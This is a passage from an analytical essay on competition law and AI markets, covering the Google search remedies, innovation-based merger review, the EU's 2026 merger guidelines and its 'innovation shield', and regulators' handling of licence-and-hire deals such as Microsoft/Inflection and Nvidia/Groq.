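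Google could argue that well-funded AI companies were already attacking its monopoly, so drastic measures were unnecessary. The government could argue that Google would use the same sort of contracts to capture the market for generative AI. In his ruling of 2 September 2025, Mehta accepted part of each argument. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the rise of generative AI played an important role in that decision. He also let Google go on paying for default placement. But he barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini chatbot app as well as for search, and he allowed AI companies to qualify for some of the search data that Google must now share with competitors.

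Nobody had proved that Google had a monopoly in chatbots, or was about to have one, but Judge Mehta could act on a forecast about that market because Google had already broken the law in the neighbouring one. He complained that the task required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which he did not think was a judge's strength. An error in either direction would be limited, however, because the order restricts certain contracts for a set number of years and does not force Google to give up any AI product. The order follows the approach in *United States v. Microsoft*, where uncertainty did not excuse a proven monopolist but did make the judges wary of a break-up.

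Both sides have appealed. The government wants to keep the finding that Google monopolised search but to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that sued alongside it say that without a ban on default payments Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google challenges the monopoly finding, arguing that it won its position through competition on the merits, which is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides have agreed to ask for an early hearing, from 9 December 2026, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.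 They are still disputing in Mehta's court what his order requires, and Google complains that the enforcers want measures that go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

A Virginia judge has also declined to break up Google's advertising technology business, although an earlier ruling there found parts of it to be an illegal monopoly. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the two federal agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

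### Too early or too late

In 2012, nobody could have met the test that Polster and Davila later applied to stop Facebook's purchase of Instagram. By 2020, the FTC had Facebook's internal emails and knew how large Instagram had become, but TikTok had arrived. By 2025, in Boasberg's view, the market described in the FTC's complaint no longer existed.

Waiting improves some of the evidence, as Hemphill and Wu argue, but not the evidence of how likely the target was to succeed alone, because the target is no longer independent once the deal closes. An enforcer who waits thirteen years will know hardly more about that than on the first day, and competitors might appear in the meantime for unrelated reasons, which would help the defendant.

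Enforcers can avoid some of these difficulties through their choice of claims. They do better when they can show that a company already has power, as the FTC did with Illumina's machines, than when they must predict a newcomer's success. The FTC can also challenge old purchases through its own procedure, which covers past conduct. If the appeals court adopts the states' two steps, enforcers could still prove in a late case that a purchase was illegal, although the judge might find little left to repair.

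None of these routes helps much with a small AI developer that a large company buys in its first year. Its products are too new for anyone to say it will probably succeed, and the buyer may control nothing that its competitors need. If officials allow the deal and challenge it later, the litigation alone is likely to take years. The judges in *United States v. Microsoft* remarked that six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry. The Department of Justice sued Google over search in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and more than six years later the case is still in the courts.

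## Judging a merger by research projects instead of products

A young AI company may have nothing on sale, but it has research under way, and officials reviewing a merger can ask who else is trying to solve the same problem. They can usually answer that question more reliably than they can predict whether the company will succeed. American officials began building merger cases this way in the 1990s.

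### Competition between laboratories

In 1993 the Department of Justice sued to stop General Motors from selling its Allison division to ZF, a German competitor. The two companies made most of the world's heavy automatic transmissions for buses and lorries. They competed for American customers in only a few products, so an ordinary review would have covered only a small part of the deal. The department argued that they also competed to design better transmissions, and that a single owner would have less reason to improve them. The companies abandoned the sale, so no judge ruled on the argument.

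In 1995 two of the department's officials, the economist Richard Gilbert and the lawyer Steven Sunshine, set out a method for analysing what they called innovation markets, meaning groups of competing research efforts. Officials first list where the merging companies' research overlaps, then which other organisations could do comparable research. They ask whether competition in existing products would keep the merged company inventing. Finally, they estimate how the merger would change what the company spends on research and what it gets for the money.

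The American agencies adopted the term "innovation market" that year in their guidelines on licensing patents. They would define such a market only when the research needed specialised assets that particular firms held. They would normally not challenge a licensing agreement if at least four other independent organisations had the assets and incentive to do similar research.

In 1996 the FTC applied the idea to the merger of Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz, the Swiss drug companies that became Novartis. Nobody yet sold a gene therapy, but the two companies controlled so many key patents that almost anyone developing one would need their permission. The FTC made them license patents to a competitor. The agency expected the first products by 2000 and sales of up to $45 billion by 2010, but American regulators did not approve a gene therapy until 2017. The case did not depend on this forecast, because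 the FTC could establish in 1996 who held the patents.

The method looked weaker after the FTC reviewed Genzyme's 2001 purchase of Novazyme. They were the only two companies developing an enzyme treatment for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disease that often kills infants. The FTC closed its investigation in 2004 without acting. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, saw no sound basis for presuming that fewer research programmes meant less innovation, and no evidence that the merger had slowed the work. Genzyme brought a treatment to market in 2006, which shows that one owner can finish a project, but not whether two competing owners would have finished sooner.

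### Pesticides that nobody had invented yet

The European Commission went further in 2017, when it reviewed a merger worth about $130 billion between the American chemical companies Dow and DuPont. Some of its objections concerned pesticides already on sale, but it also objected that the merged company would discover fewer new ones.

A pesticide takes roughly ten years to go from discovery to market, so officials could not identify the products that farmers might lose. They instead divided research into innovation spaces, areas in which firms compete before they have products to sell. Each space grouped the crops and pests that a laboratory might target, such as weeds in cereal fields. Officials also looked at the industry as a whole, because researchers who find a useful chemical may not know at first which pest it will kill.

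Dow and DuPont were two of only five companies in the world that could take a pesticide from discovery through testing to global sales. To see how much each contributed to research, officials examined patents and gave more weight to those that other inventors cited often. They also relied on the companies' internal documents, which pointed to cuts in research after the merger, and on earlier mergers in the industry, which they thought had reduced research.

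A merger might reduce two laboratories to one even when neither owner has a product to protect, as an invented example shows. Each laboratory costs $30 million to run and has a 50 per cent chance of discovering a herbicide. A company with the only new herbicide earns $100 million. If both laboratories succeed, separate owners earn $30 million each, while a single owner would earn $110 million.

A separate company that succeeds therefore earns $65 million on average, because its rival succeeds half the time. Its expected income is $32.5 million, so the company funds the laboratory. A merged company counts only what the second laboratory adds to its income. In a quarter of cases only the second laboratory succeeds, which adds $100 million, and in another quarter both succeed, which adds $10 million. The expected gain is $27.5 million, less than the laboratory costs, so the merged company closes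 it, and the chance that farmers get at least one new herbicide falls from 75 to 50 per cent.

The economists Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo objected that a merged company may innovate more if it stops duplicating work and concentrates its effort. In the example, the merger would make a new herbicide more likely if pooling the two teams raised the surviving laboratory's chance of success above 75 per cent. Theory alone could not settle this, so the Commission's documents about planned cuts mattered. Dow and DuPont agreed to sell most of DuPont's pesticide business, including its global research organisation, and no court reviewed the Commission's theory.

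### What the Commission adopted

The Commission announced new Merger Guidelines on 7 December 2026. They replace separate sets from 2004 and 2008 and apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027. Journalists described their direction differently, and both descriptions fit. Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) reports that Germany and France had pushed for changes, while The Brussels Times put killer acquisitions in its headline. In *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected the April 2026 draft to have a neutral effect overall, with more favourable treatment for some deals that bring efficiencies and stricter review for buyers with entrenched power.

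According to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, a merger could harm future competition under the draft if the merged company stopped or delayed overlapping research, slowed the whole industry's innovation by combining research capabilities, or dropped plans to invest and expand. The first harm covers killer acquisitions, and the second resembles Dow/DuPont. The draft's test was whether a merger significantly impedes "the process of innovation rivalry", so officials would not have to name the lost product. The law firm Freshfields complained in its consultation response (Freshfields, 2026) that companies have no clear way to rebut such a theory.

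The draft also set no time limit for a target to become a serious competitor. If a start-up has a 10 per cent chance of doing so in each year that it has not yet succeeded, its chance is 19 per cent over two years and 65 per cent over ten, passing 50 per cent in the seventh year. A two-year limit gives buyers an incentive to acquire start-ups early, and a long forecast removes it. But a long forecast also lets officials meet the EU's more-likely-than-not standard by looking further ahead, where the evidence is worst. Freshfields wanted the Commission's burden to grow with the length of the forecast, and Cleary Gottlieb notes that EU courts already require stronger evidence for more distant effects.

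Buyers of small innovators gained an "innovation shield" that protects qualifying deals from intervention. BCLP's *The Draft EU Merger Guidelines* (2026) points out that guidelines cannot change the underlying legal tests, so a deal outside the shield is still lawful unless the Commission proves harm.

### The shield's conditions

Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's Draft Merger Guidelines and the "Innovation Shield"* quotes the conditions below from the April draft. Which one applies depends on how the two companies' activities overlap.

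| Overlap between the merging companies | Condition in the April 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| None, now or expected, in the same market or innovation space or in a closely related one | No further condition |
| One company's research project and the other's existing business | Market share of no more than 40%, individually or combined, and at least three other firms with independent research projects of similar competitive potential |
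| Research projects on both sides | At least three other firms with independent research projects of similar competitive potential |
| Research capabilities on both sides | Combined share below 25%, both in the innovation space and across the industry |
| Supplier, customer or otherwise closely related markets | Combined market share of no more than 40% |

An exception helps companies that are trying to catch up. If an established company buys a start-up with a research project, the shield can apply even when the deal fails the 40 per cent test or the three-firm test. The buyer must not be the largest firm in the relevant market or a gatekeeper (a large platform, such as Google or Apple, that the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act). The exception does not cover overlaps between two research projects or between research capabilities.

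Lawyers read the gatekeeper rule differently. On Wolters Kluwer's reading, a gatekeeper loses only the exception and can still use the shield if it meets the ordinary conditions. Freshfields thinks gatekeepers buying such start-ups also lose the ordinary route for overlaps with an existing business or a related market. Skadden's *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026) says the rule excludes them from the shield altogether. A gatekeeper with 10 per cent of a market and facing ten strong rival projects would get the shield only on the first reading.

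The December announcement, set out in EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), keeps the shield but gives no percentages or number of rival projects. A company planning a deal therefore needs to check the draft's figures of 40 per cent, 25 per cent and three rival projects against the adopted guidelines.

The description of the shield's scope changed between April and December. In April it covered unproblematic mergers "involving small innovative companies, including start-ups and R&D projects", according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines*. The December version omits "small" and refers to "R&D projects and innovative startups". Freshfields had complained in June that the draft did not define a small company. The Commission may have removed the limit in response, or it may only have been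 shortening the text.

### Dominant buyers and entrenchment

Under the draft, a deal could also be harmful if it entrenched the buyer's dominant position. The buyer had to be dominant already in a closely related market and gain control of assets that created or reinforced barriers to other firms. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission often presumes dominance at shares above 40 to 50 per cent, so most companies that fail the shield's 40 per cent test are near or above the level at which entrenchment becomes relevant. The Commission's December list of key elements includes revised guidance on market power but does not use the word "entrenchment".

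The theory can cover purchases that aren't killer acquisitions, such as Facebook's purchase of Instagram, because a product that the buyer keeps and develops can still make the buyer harder to challenge. The draft gave particular weight to a target that had scarce capabilities and threatened the buyer from a neighbouring market, a description that fits Netscape fairly well.

The Commission developed the theory in 2023, when it blocked Booking, the hotel reservation company, from buying the flight agency eTraveli. Officials feared that flights would bring more customers to Booking's hotel business and make that business harder for rivals to challenge. Booking appealed, and the EU's General Court had not ruled as of May 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb.

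Freshfields objects that almost any useful purchase strengthens a dominant company's main business, so the theory's only real limit is that the buyer must be dominant. This is a serious problem because, although the draft exempted assets with "no plausible connection" to the buyer's core market, few companies buy such assets. A better limit would require officials to show that competitors need the asset and could not readily obtain a substitute, as the FTC did with Illumina's machines.

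### An AI laboratory with one good idea

Suppose an AI developer with 35 per cent of European sales of general-purpose models, more than anyone else, wants to buy a laboratory that has 25 researchers and sells nothing. In tests on small models, the laboratory's new training method needs a third of the usual computation. The developer isn't a gatekeeper, and it has its own team working on cheaper training. Assume that it is buying the whole company, not just licensing the method and hiring the staff, and that the deal reaches the Commission. It might not, because the EU's notification thresholds depend on turnover and the laboratory has none.

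If the adopted shield still requires a small company, officials must decide whether the laboratory is one. It has few employees, but investors might value it at several billion dollars.

The merger does not meet the condition for companies with no overlap, because the laboratory's method is an ingredient of the developer's product and both companies are researching cheaper training. Even if the developer successfully argued that the two teams use different techniques and so work in different innovation spaces, those spaces would still be closely related.

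The next step is to assess the overlap between the laboratory's project and the developer's existing models. The developer passes the 40 per cent test with a 35 per cent share, but that figure depends on officials accepting the market used to calculate it. Its share might be 45 per cent if they count only sales of models for writing software, or 15 per cent if they count all use, including use of models that anyone can download free. Research-based review was supposed to reduce the dependence on market definition, but here the result of the first half of the test still depends on it.

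The second half requires three other firms with projects of similar competitive potential. Five invented candidates show how little the number settles.

| Rival project | Reason to count it | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's secret programme | It has the chips to use a good method at once | Outsiders don't know whether its method works |
| A start-up that has tested a similar method on small models | Its results match the laboratory's | It cannot pay for a large training run |
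| A Chinese laboratory that releases its models openly | Its method already works on large models | It saves much less computation |
| A university group | It has published an equally good idea | It is not a firm and plans no product |
| A start-up partly owned by the buyer | Its early results are strong | It may not be independent |

An official could count anywhere from none to four of these, depending largely on how strict they are and what they compare the projects with. The draft compared rival projects with the potential of the merged company, which would have both the new method and the developer's chips and customers. By that standard, only other large developers are likely to count. If officials compare rivals with the laboratory alone, the two start-ups are much more likely to count.

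Officials can demand documents and test results from the rivals, but a rival that wants the Commission to stop the deal has reason to play down its own research. Even an honest answer may not help much, since a method that works on small models can fail on large ones, and nobody knows whether it will until someone pays for the experiment.

Counting firms also leaves out how closely their chances of success are linked. If three rival methods each have a 20 per cent chance of working and rest on different ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. If all three rest on the same idea, it could be as low as 20 per cent. Three start-ups copying the same paper would still meet the draft's requirement that projects be independent of the merging companies.

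This buyer can't use the catch-up exception because it is the largest firm. A competitor with 34 per cent could use it and ignore the count of rivals, although the two purchases would have almost the same effect. Freshfields makes the same complaint using the example of a market where five firms have 21, 20, 20, 20 and 19 per cent. The largest firm there probably has little power.

The exception might not help the second-largest developer much either. If that developer also has a team working on cheaper training, the deal involves two overlapping research projects, and the draft always required three similar rivals in such cases. Wolters Kluwer calls this a strange choice, because purchases made early in research may do the most to help a follower catch up. This gap in the exception is especially wide in AI, since almost every serious developer does research on training.

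The capabilities test then requires a combined share below 25 per cent, and officials must choose what to measure. The developer and the laboratory might together account for 22 per cent of the industry's research spending, 30 per cent of its AI chips and 10 per cent of its widely cited papers. Patent citations were a reasonable guide in Dow/DuPont because chemical companies patent what they discover. AI developers keep many of their best methods secret, so the same measure would favour companies that publish. Freshfields wants the Commission to say how it will calculate the share, and Hogan Lovells, in its commentary on the draft, expects that many uses of the shield will need careful and factually difficult analysis.

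If officials treat the training method as something the laboratory would have supplied to developers, the related-markets test applies, and the developer passes it at 35 per cent without any count of rivals.

This deal will probably fall outside the shield, most likely because of the requirement for three rival projects. The Commission would then have to prove harm, and the killer acquisition theory would fit poorly, because a developer that buys a cheaper training method has good reason to use it. The more plausible harm is that other developers would lose access to the method. Officials should therefore find out whether the laboratory had planned to license it widely, which its emails and draft contracts may show. That is easier to establish than whether its research had "similar" potential to another developer's.

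### When the challenger is also a giant

Wolters Kluwer's main criticism is that large platforms often compete by entering one another's markets, and that buying a start-up is a quick way in. Largely excluding gatekeepers from the shield may therefore protect the leading firm in each market from competition. Truth on the Market raised a similar concern about scrutiny of AI alliances. Under the draft, a gatekeeper with 5 per cent of AI model sales could not have used the catch-up exception to buy a laboratory, but a developer with 34 per cent could have, provided that it was not a gatekeeper and another developer was larger.

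The simplest reply is that a merger that loses the shield faces only an ordinary review. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission approved more than 99 per cent of the deals it reviewed over the past ten years, and cleared 95 per cent without conditions. These figures are reassuring about ordinary deals, but they include few purchases of start-ups by gatekeepers and none of the deals that companies never attempted. In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, written for the consumer organisation BEUC, Barbini and Renié (2026) argue that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups, the gap between prices and costs. But an average over all mergers doesn't show what happens when one giant enters another's market through an acquisition.

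Microsoft's position in mid-1994, before Netscape had released its browser, suggests a better answer. Microsoft had no browser, so it would not have been the largest firm in that market. If it had bought Netscape then, it would have looked like an outsider buying a start-up to catch up, and the exception could have protected the deal from every theory of harm, including entrenchment. A gatekeeper condition is a crude way to detect power in a neighbouring market, such as Microsoft's power in operating systems.

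Freshfields proposes limiting the exclusion to deals related to the platform services for which the Commission designated the gatekeeper. A company designated for its phone software could then use the exception to buy a maker of accounting software. This would answer much of the criticism, as long as officials judged correctly which purchases were related. In 1994, for example, they would have had to see that a web browser might one day threaten Windows.

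## Licence-and-hire deals between large AI companies and start-ups

The European guidelines, including their innovation shield, apply only when one company takes control of another. Since March 2024, large technology companies have repeatedly obtained an AI start-up's researchers and technology without buying the start-up. In an ordinary "acqui-hire", a company buys a start-up mainly for its staff. People in the industry call these newer deals "reverse acqui-hires" because the staff leave the start-up instead of being acquired with it.

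### How the deals work

The two companies usually sign several contracts at about the same time, as the American Action Forum explains in *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. The large company pays for a non-exclusive licence to use the start-up's models, code or chip designs, which the start-up still owns and may license to others. The start-up often uses the fee to pay off its investors. The founders and key engineers resign, and the large company hires them immediately. It may also pay the start-up to promise not to sue over the hiring. The start-up carries on with fewer people and often a different business.

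Suppose a large company would pay $1 billion for a start-up whose investors own 70 per cent of it. In a sale, the investors would receive $700 million. If the large company instead pays a $1 billion licence fee and the start-up distributes $900 million of it, the investors receive $630 million and still own 70 per cent of what remains, including the other $100 million, so they end up in much the same position. The large company gets the people and technology it wanted without taking on any customers, debts or brand it didn't want.

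After a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up's staff can be working for the large company within weeks. A reportable purchase has to wait for the agencies' review, which can take many months if they investigate.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. Its main product was Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a sympathetic companion. Microsoft invested in the company and gave it a line of credit. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan, and nearly all of Inflection's staff went with them.

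Microsoft paid about $650 million, according to a letter to the US antitrust agencies that Senator Warren's office (2026) published. The American Action Forum divides this into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue, and says that 70 employees moved. The total comes to about $9.3 million per employee, although some of it paid for technology and it excludes their salaries. British officials removed the sums from their account before publishing it, so it can't be used to check these figures.

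The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the contracts in more detail. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claim over the hiring. Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit and relaxed the limits on how Inflection could spend the money. It also agreed to have the people it had just hired provide engineering help to Inflection, which needed them to keep things running.

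Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned from consumers to business customers. In August 2024 it announced a limit on how many messages free users could send to Pi.

### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia dominates the market for AI training chips. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained models. On 24 December 2025 they announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hire its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech* (Shannon, 2026) reports that roughly 80 per cent of Groq's engineers moved to Nvidia.

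The price of Nvidia's deal with Groq is uncertain. Shannon and the senators put it at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. One figure may cover only the licence and the other the hiring as well, but nobody has established this, as The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* points out. Either would be a large sum for a licence that leaves Groq free to sell the same rights to Nvidia's competitors.

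According to The Next Web, Groq was one of the most credible independent challengers in inference chips. Since the deal it has been raising $650 million to rebuild. The senators cite a McKinsey forecast that inference will make up more than half of AI computing work by 2030, so a serious competitor in inference chips could have benefited customers a lot.

### Five more deals

| Deal | What the large company obtained | Reported sum | What followed |
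|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | A licence, the founders and about two-thirds of the staff | None in the senators' letter | The FTC opened an informal inquiry |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | A licence and the co-founders | None in the senators' letter | The Justice Department opened an investigation |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | 49 per cent of the company, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang | Over $14 billion | Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 contractors, and lost Google and other customers |
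| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | A licence, two co-founders and the research team | $2.4 billion | Cognition AI bought the rest of Windsurf the same month |
| Nvidia and Poolside, by September 2026 | A licence to Poolside's "model factory" and 109 staff | $6 billion | – |

Meta's deal is a mixed case because Meta bought shares. The Poolside figures come only from The Next Web. The deals with reported sums, including Inflection and Groq, total between $40 billion and $43 billion.

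### Whether staff and a licence are "assets"

The American notification rules apply only to purchases of voting shares or assets. A company doesn't own its employees, so hiring them is not in itself an acquisition. The agencies have long treated an exclusive patent licence as an asset, because the owner gives up even its own right to use the invention, whereas a non-exclusive licence takes nothing away from the owner. If each contract is considered separately, the companies in a deal like Nvidia's have nothing to report. Meta's share purchase would count only if the shares carried votes.

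Officials can consider the contracts together. Under an anti-avoidance rule, they disregard any arrangement that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" notification and look at the substance of the transaction. The rule covers the same sort of behaviour as pricing drug deals just below the reporting threshold, and a similar rule might be useful where AI safety duties begin at a fixed amount of computation. But the agencies have to show that avoidance was the purpose, and a company may have had another reason. Microsoft told British officials that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. If that is true, it would have had a good reason not to buy Inflection even without merger law.

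Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's assets, whether or not the deal must be reported. Courts have read "assets" broadly. In 1960 a federal judge in New York treated Columbia Pictures' long-term rights to distribute another studio's films on television as assets under section 7. The Next Web expects the government to have difficulty challenging the Groq deal because a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. That argument is a good defence to the ordinary notification rule but a weaker one to section 7, which doesn't require the buyer to gain control.

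Under section 7, the government has the difficult task of explaining why hiring a team is an acquisition when hiring one engineer isn't. It could argue that the licence, the payment to investors and the waiver make the whole arrangement equivalent to a purchase. In *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, the law firm Mintz treats the reach of the current statutes as an open question and notes that there has been little litigation over such deals in AI.

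A case under section 2 of the Sherman Act would not require officials to show that the deal acquired "assets". Under the test from *United States v. Microsoft*, Nvidia's position in training chips is a plausible starting point for proving a monopoly. It would be harder to connect that monopoly to Groq, whose chips do a different job, unless officials could show that customers might have shifted spending from one kind of chip to the other.

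### What the agencies have done

In a January 2026 interview, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said his agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work", referring to talent deals, as Mintz reports. He said that no single rule could determine when a talent deal becomes an acquisition that companies must report, and that the FTC might issue guidance. The day before, commissioner Mark Meador had warned companies against "creative deal structures" and said the FTC could examine a talent deal even if nobody had filed for review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026).

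Ferguson blamed the deals on the Biden administration, which he said had tried to block everything. The American Action Forum cites research that partly supports him. The agencies challenged five purchases of start-ups from 2011 to 2019 and fourteen from 2020 to 2023, a rise from about one every two years to three or four a year. Microsoft, Amazon and Google may well have had this increase in mind in 2024. It does not explain the later and larger deals well, because Meta, Google and Nvidia made theirs with Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq after Biden had left office. Speed, or a wish to avoid review by any administration, would explain those better.

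The Justice Department opened its inquiry into Groq soon after the December announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. Reuters, relying on a *New York Times* report, says the department could seek a fine but would probably not require the companies to undo the deal. The department had announced no outcome by late October 2026.

A fine alone would deter few buyers. The maximum penalty for failing to notify was $53,088 a day in 2025, so a company that ignored the rule for a year would owe at most $19.4 million, or about 0.1 per cent of $17 billion. A buyer that expected a review to delay the deal by several months, or to end in a lawsuit, would willingly pay that.

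The department's other Nvidia inquiry concerns an outright acquisition. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. Officials are examining whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, as Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and has promised to keep the platform open.

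Officials can ask what the Hugging Face deal would do to competition while the company is still independent, whereas for Groq they are asking whether there was a deal to review, and the engineers have already left. Yet Groq cost more and competed more closely with Nvidia. Hugging Face may also be the easier case to prove because, like Illumina's machines, it is something rivals already use. For Groq, officials might have to show that a young company would have succeeded, which is harder to find out now than it was in December 2025.

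### How Britain claimed the Inflection deal

British officials have power over a deal when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise means the activities of a business, or part of them, so it need not be a company. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court distinguished enterprises from bare assets in a case about SeaFrance, a failed ferry operator whose ships Eurotunnel had bought. A buyer acquires an enterprise if it gets more than it could have by picking up equipment and workers separately on the open market, because the people and equipment had already been working together. Otherwise it acquires only bare assets.

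Microsoft argued that it had hired individuals, each of whom had resigned and accepted a separate offer, and that the hiring didn't depend on a minimum number agreeing to come. It said the licence merely protected its new employees from lawsuits over using what they knew. Inflection still owned Pi and was free to develop or sell it.

The CMA noted that Microsoft had paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive their claims before making the job offers, which depended on that waiver. Microsoft had obtained a team with shared projects and working habits that could start on its products at once. Because models become obsolete so fast, officials saw the team as the core of the business, and said the staff and their know-how would have been enough even without the licence. British guidance already allowed for this, but the CMA had not applied it to a deal of this kind before, according to the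 law firm Weil.

The deal also had to be big enough. Inflection's British revenue was too small for the turnover test, so officials used a second test, under which the merged businesses must supply at least 25 per cent of some product in the UK and the deal must add to that share. They measured visits to chatbot websites. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had at most 5 per cent, too little to reach 25 per cent together. But officials also counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it influence over OpenAI's policy. This brought the combined share to between 60 and 70 per cent.

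The CMA could not have used this test against a buyer without a popular chatbot. A law in force since January 2025 fills much of that gap. It covers a buyer with 33 per cent of any market and more than £350 million of British turnover if the target has some link to the UK, even if the two companies don't compete.

### Why Britain then cleared it

On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots in the data. Visits to Pi barely grew in early 2024, while visits to many rivals rose. Competitors told the CMA that Pi's emotional style put no real pressure on them and that they could copy it if users came to want it. Inflection had only begun to offer models to businesses, and none of the potential customers the CMA heard from saw any reason to prefer them to established ones.

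This finding deserves some weight, because the threshold for investigating further was low and the CMA could have objected to the loss of Inflection's efforts to innovate, as it did with Giphy. After examining Inflection's plans, the CMA concluded that little would be lost.

The CMA's reasoning on jurisdiction is in some tension with its reasoning on harm, though. It established jurisdiction by treating the team as the core of the business, but judged harm mostly by Pi's performance and what Inflection planned to build next. A team whose first chatbot fails may do better with its second product, and Inflection's model was already about as capable as many competitors' and cost less to train and run than some leading models. Officials had no good way to estimate the probability that a second product would succeed. Microsoft, which paid about $650 million, may have seen value in that possibility,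 or may simply have wanted good engineers.

### Germany and the European Union

Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* describes how Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had doubted that it could review direct hiring under merger law but changed its mind over Inflection. In November 2024 it concluded that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection by acquiring its workforce and the rights to its key technology. German law lets the authority review deals worth more than €400 million even if the target has little revenue, but only if the target has substantial operations in Germany. The authority declined to review the deal because Inflection lacked such operations, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCO Finds That Microsoft’s Hiring of Key Inflection Employees* (2024).

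The European Commission got as far as deciding that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger. Legal Era's *European Commission Rules Against Merger Analysis of Inflection Staff Hiring by Microsoft* quotes the Commission calling the agreements "a structural change in the market". Microsoft replied that hiring talent promotes competition and should not count as a merger. The Next Web suggests that EU merger rules do not obviously cover a licence followed by recruitment, but the Commission's view was that they covered the Inflection deal.

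Inflection was too small for the EU's turnover thresholds, so the Commission needed a referral from a national authority under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. From 2021 it had encouraged such referrals even from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. It had used this route for Illumina's purchase of Grail and then for three other deals that the companies did not have to notify in any member state, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Illumina challenged the practice and lost in the EU's General Court in 2022. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in Illumina's favour, holding that a national authority can refer a deal only if it could review the deal under its own law.

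Seven countries had asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal, and it had until 19 September to decide. The day before the deadline, the European Commission (2024) announced that all seven had withdrawn their requests. The Dutch authority, the ACM, explained that the deal fell below the Dutch thresholds and that the authority could not yet review such deals.

Some countries have a call-in power, meaning a right to review a deal below the notification threshold. At the time of the judgment they included Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden, each with its own conditions. These countries can still refer a deal to the Commission. Within two months of the judgment, Italy used its power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers share AI chips. The Commission cleared the deal in December 2024.

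The Commission could therefore review a future deal like Inflection's, but only if the start-up does enough business in the right country. A deal with a start-up that has no European customers would probably escape review, even if European customers would have gained the most from its next product.

### Evasion or ordinary hiring

Shannon, of the Progressive Policy Institute, calls a licence-and-hire deal "an acquisition in substance but not in form". On this view, a dominant company removes a young rival and avoids the review that might have blocked the deal. The rival still exists legally but lacks the people to compete. Founders and investors do well, while employees who stay behind may be left with worthless shares. Other start-ups might then find it harder to recruit people by offering shares.

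Nvidia describes the Groq deal as the American system working as it should, promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. The American Action Forum argues more fully that such deals quickly move researchers to a company with more money and computers, in an industry where the leaders keep changing. It also says that investors get their money back and can fund the next start-up. It adds that some founders set out to assemble a team that a large company will want, so hiring that team does not remove a real competitor.

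Meador worries that a dominant company might hire researchers just to keep them from its rivals. The American Action Forum answers that such a motive would be hard to argue if the researchers face few restrictions on leaving. That is a fair test of hoarding, and officials can check it by reading the employment contracts. Large share awards that staff lose if they leave within four years can discourage them from leaving nearly as well as a formal ban on joining a competitor.

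Employees' freedom to leave is a weaker test of whether the public has lost a particular rival. Groq's engineers might all be free to leave Nvidia, but they would probably leave one at a time and for different places. The CMA's reasoning about Inflection applies here too. If a team is worth more than its members separately, their freedom to resign separately doesn't restore it. Microsoft gave British officials examples of teams that had moved between established companies and start-ups that became strong competitors. Those examples show that a team can make a new company strong, but they are less reassuring when the team is moving to the largest company.

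### The company left behind

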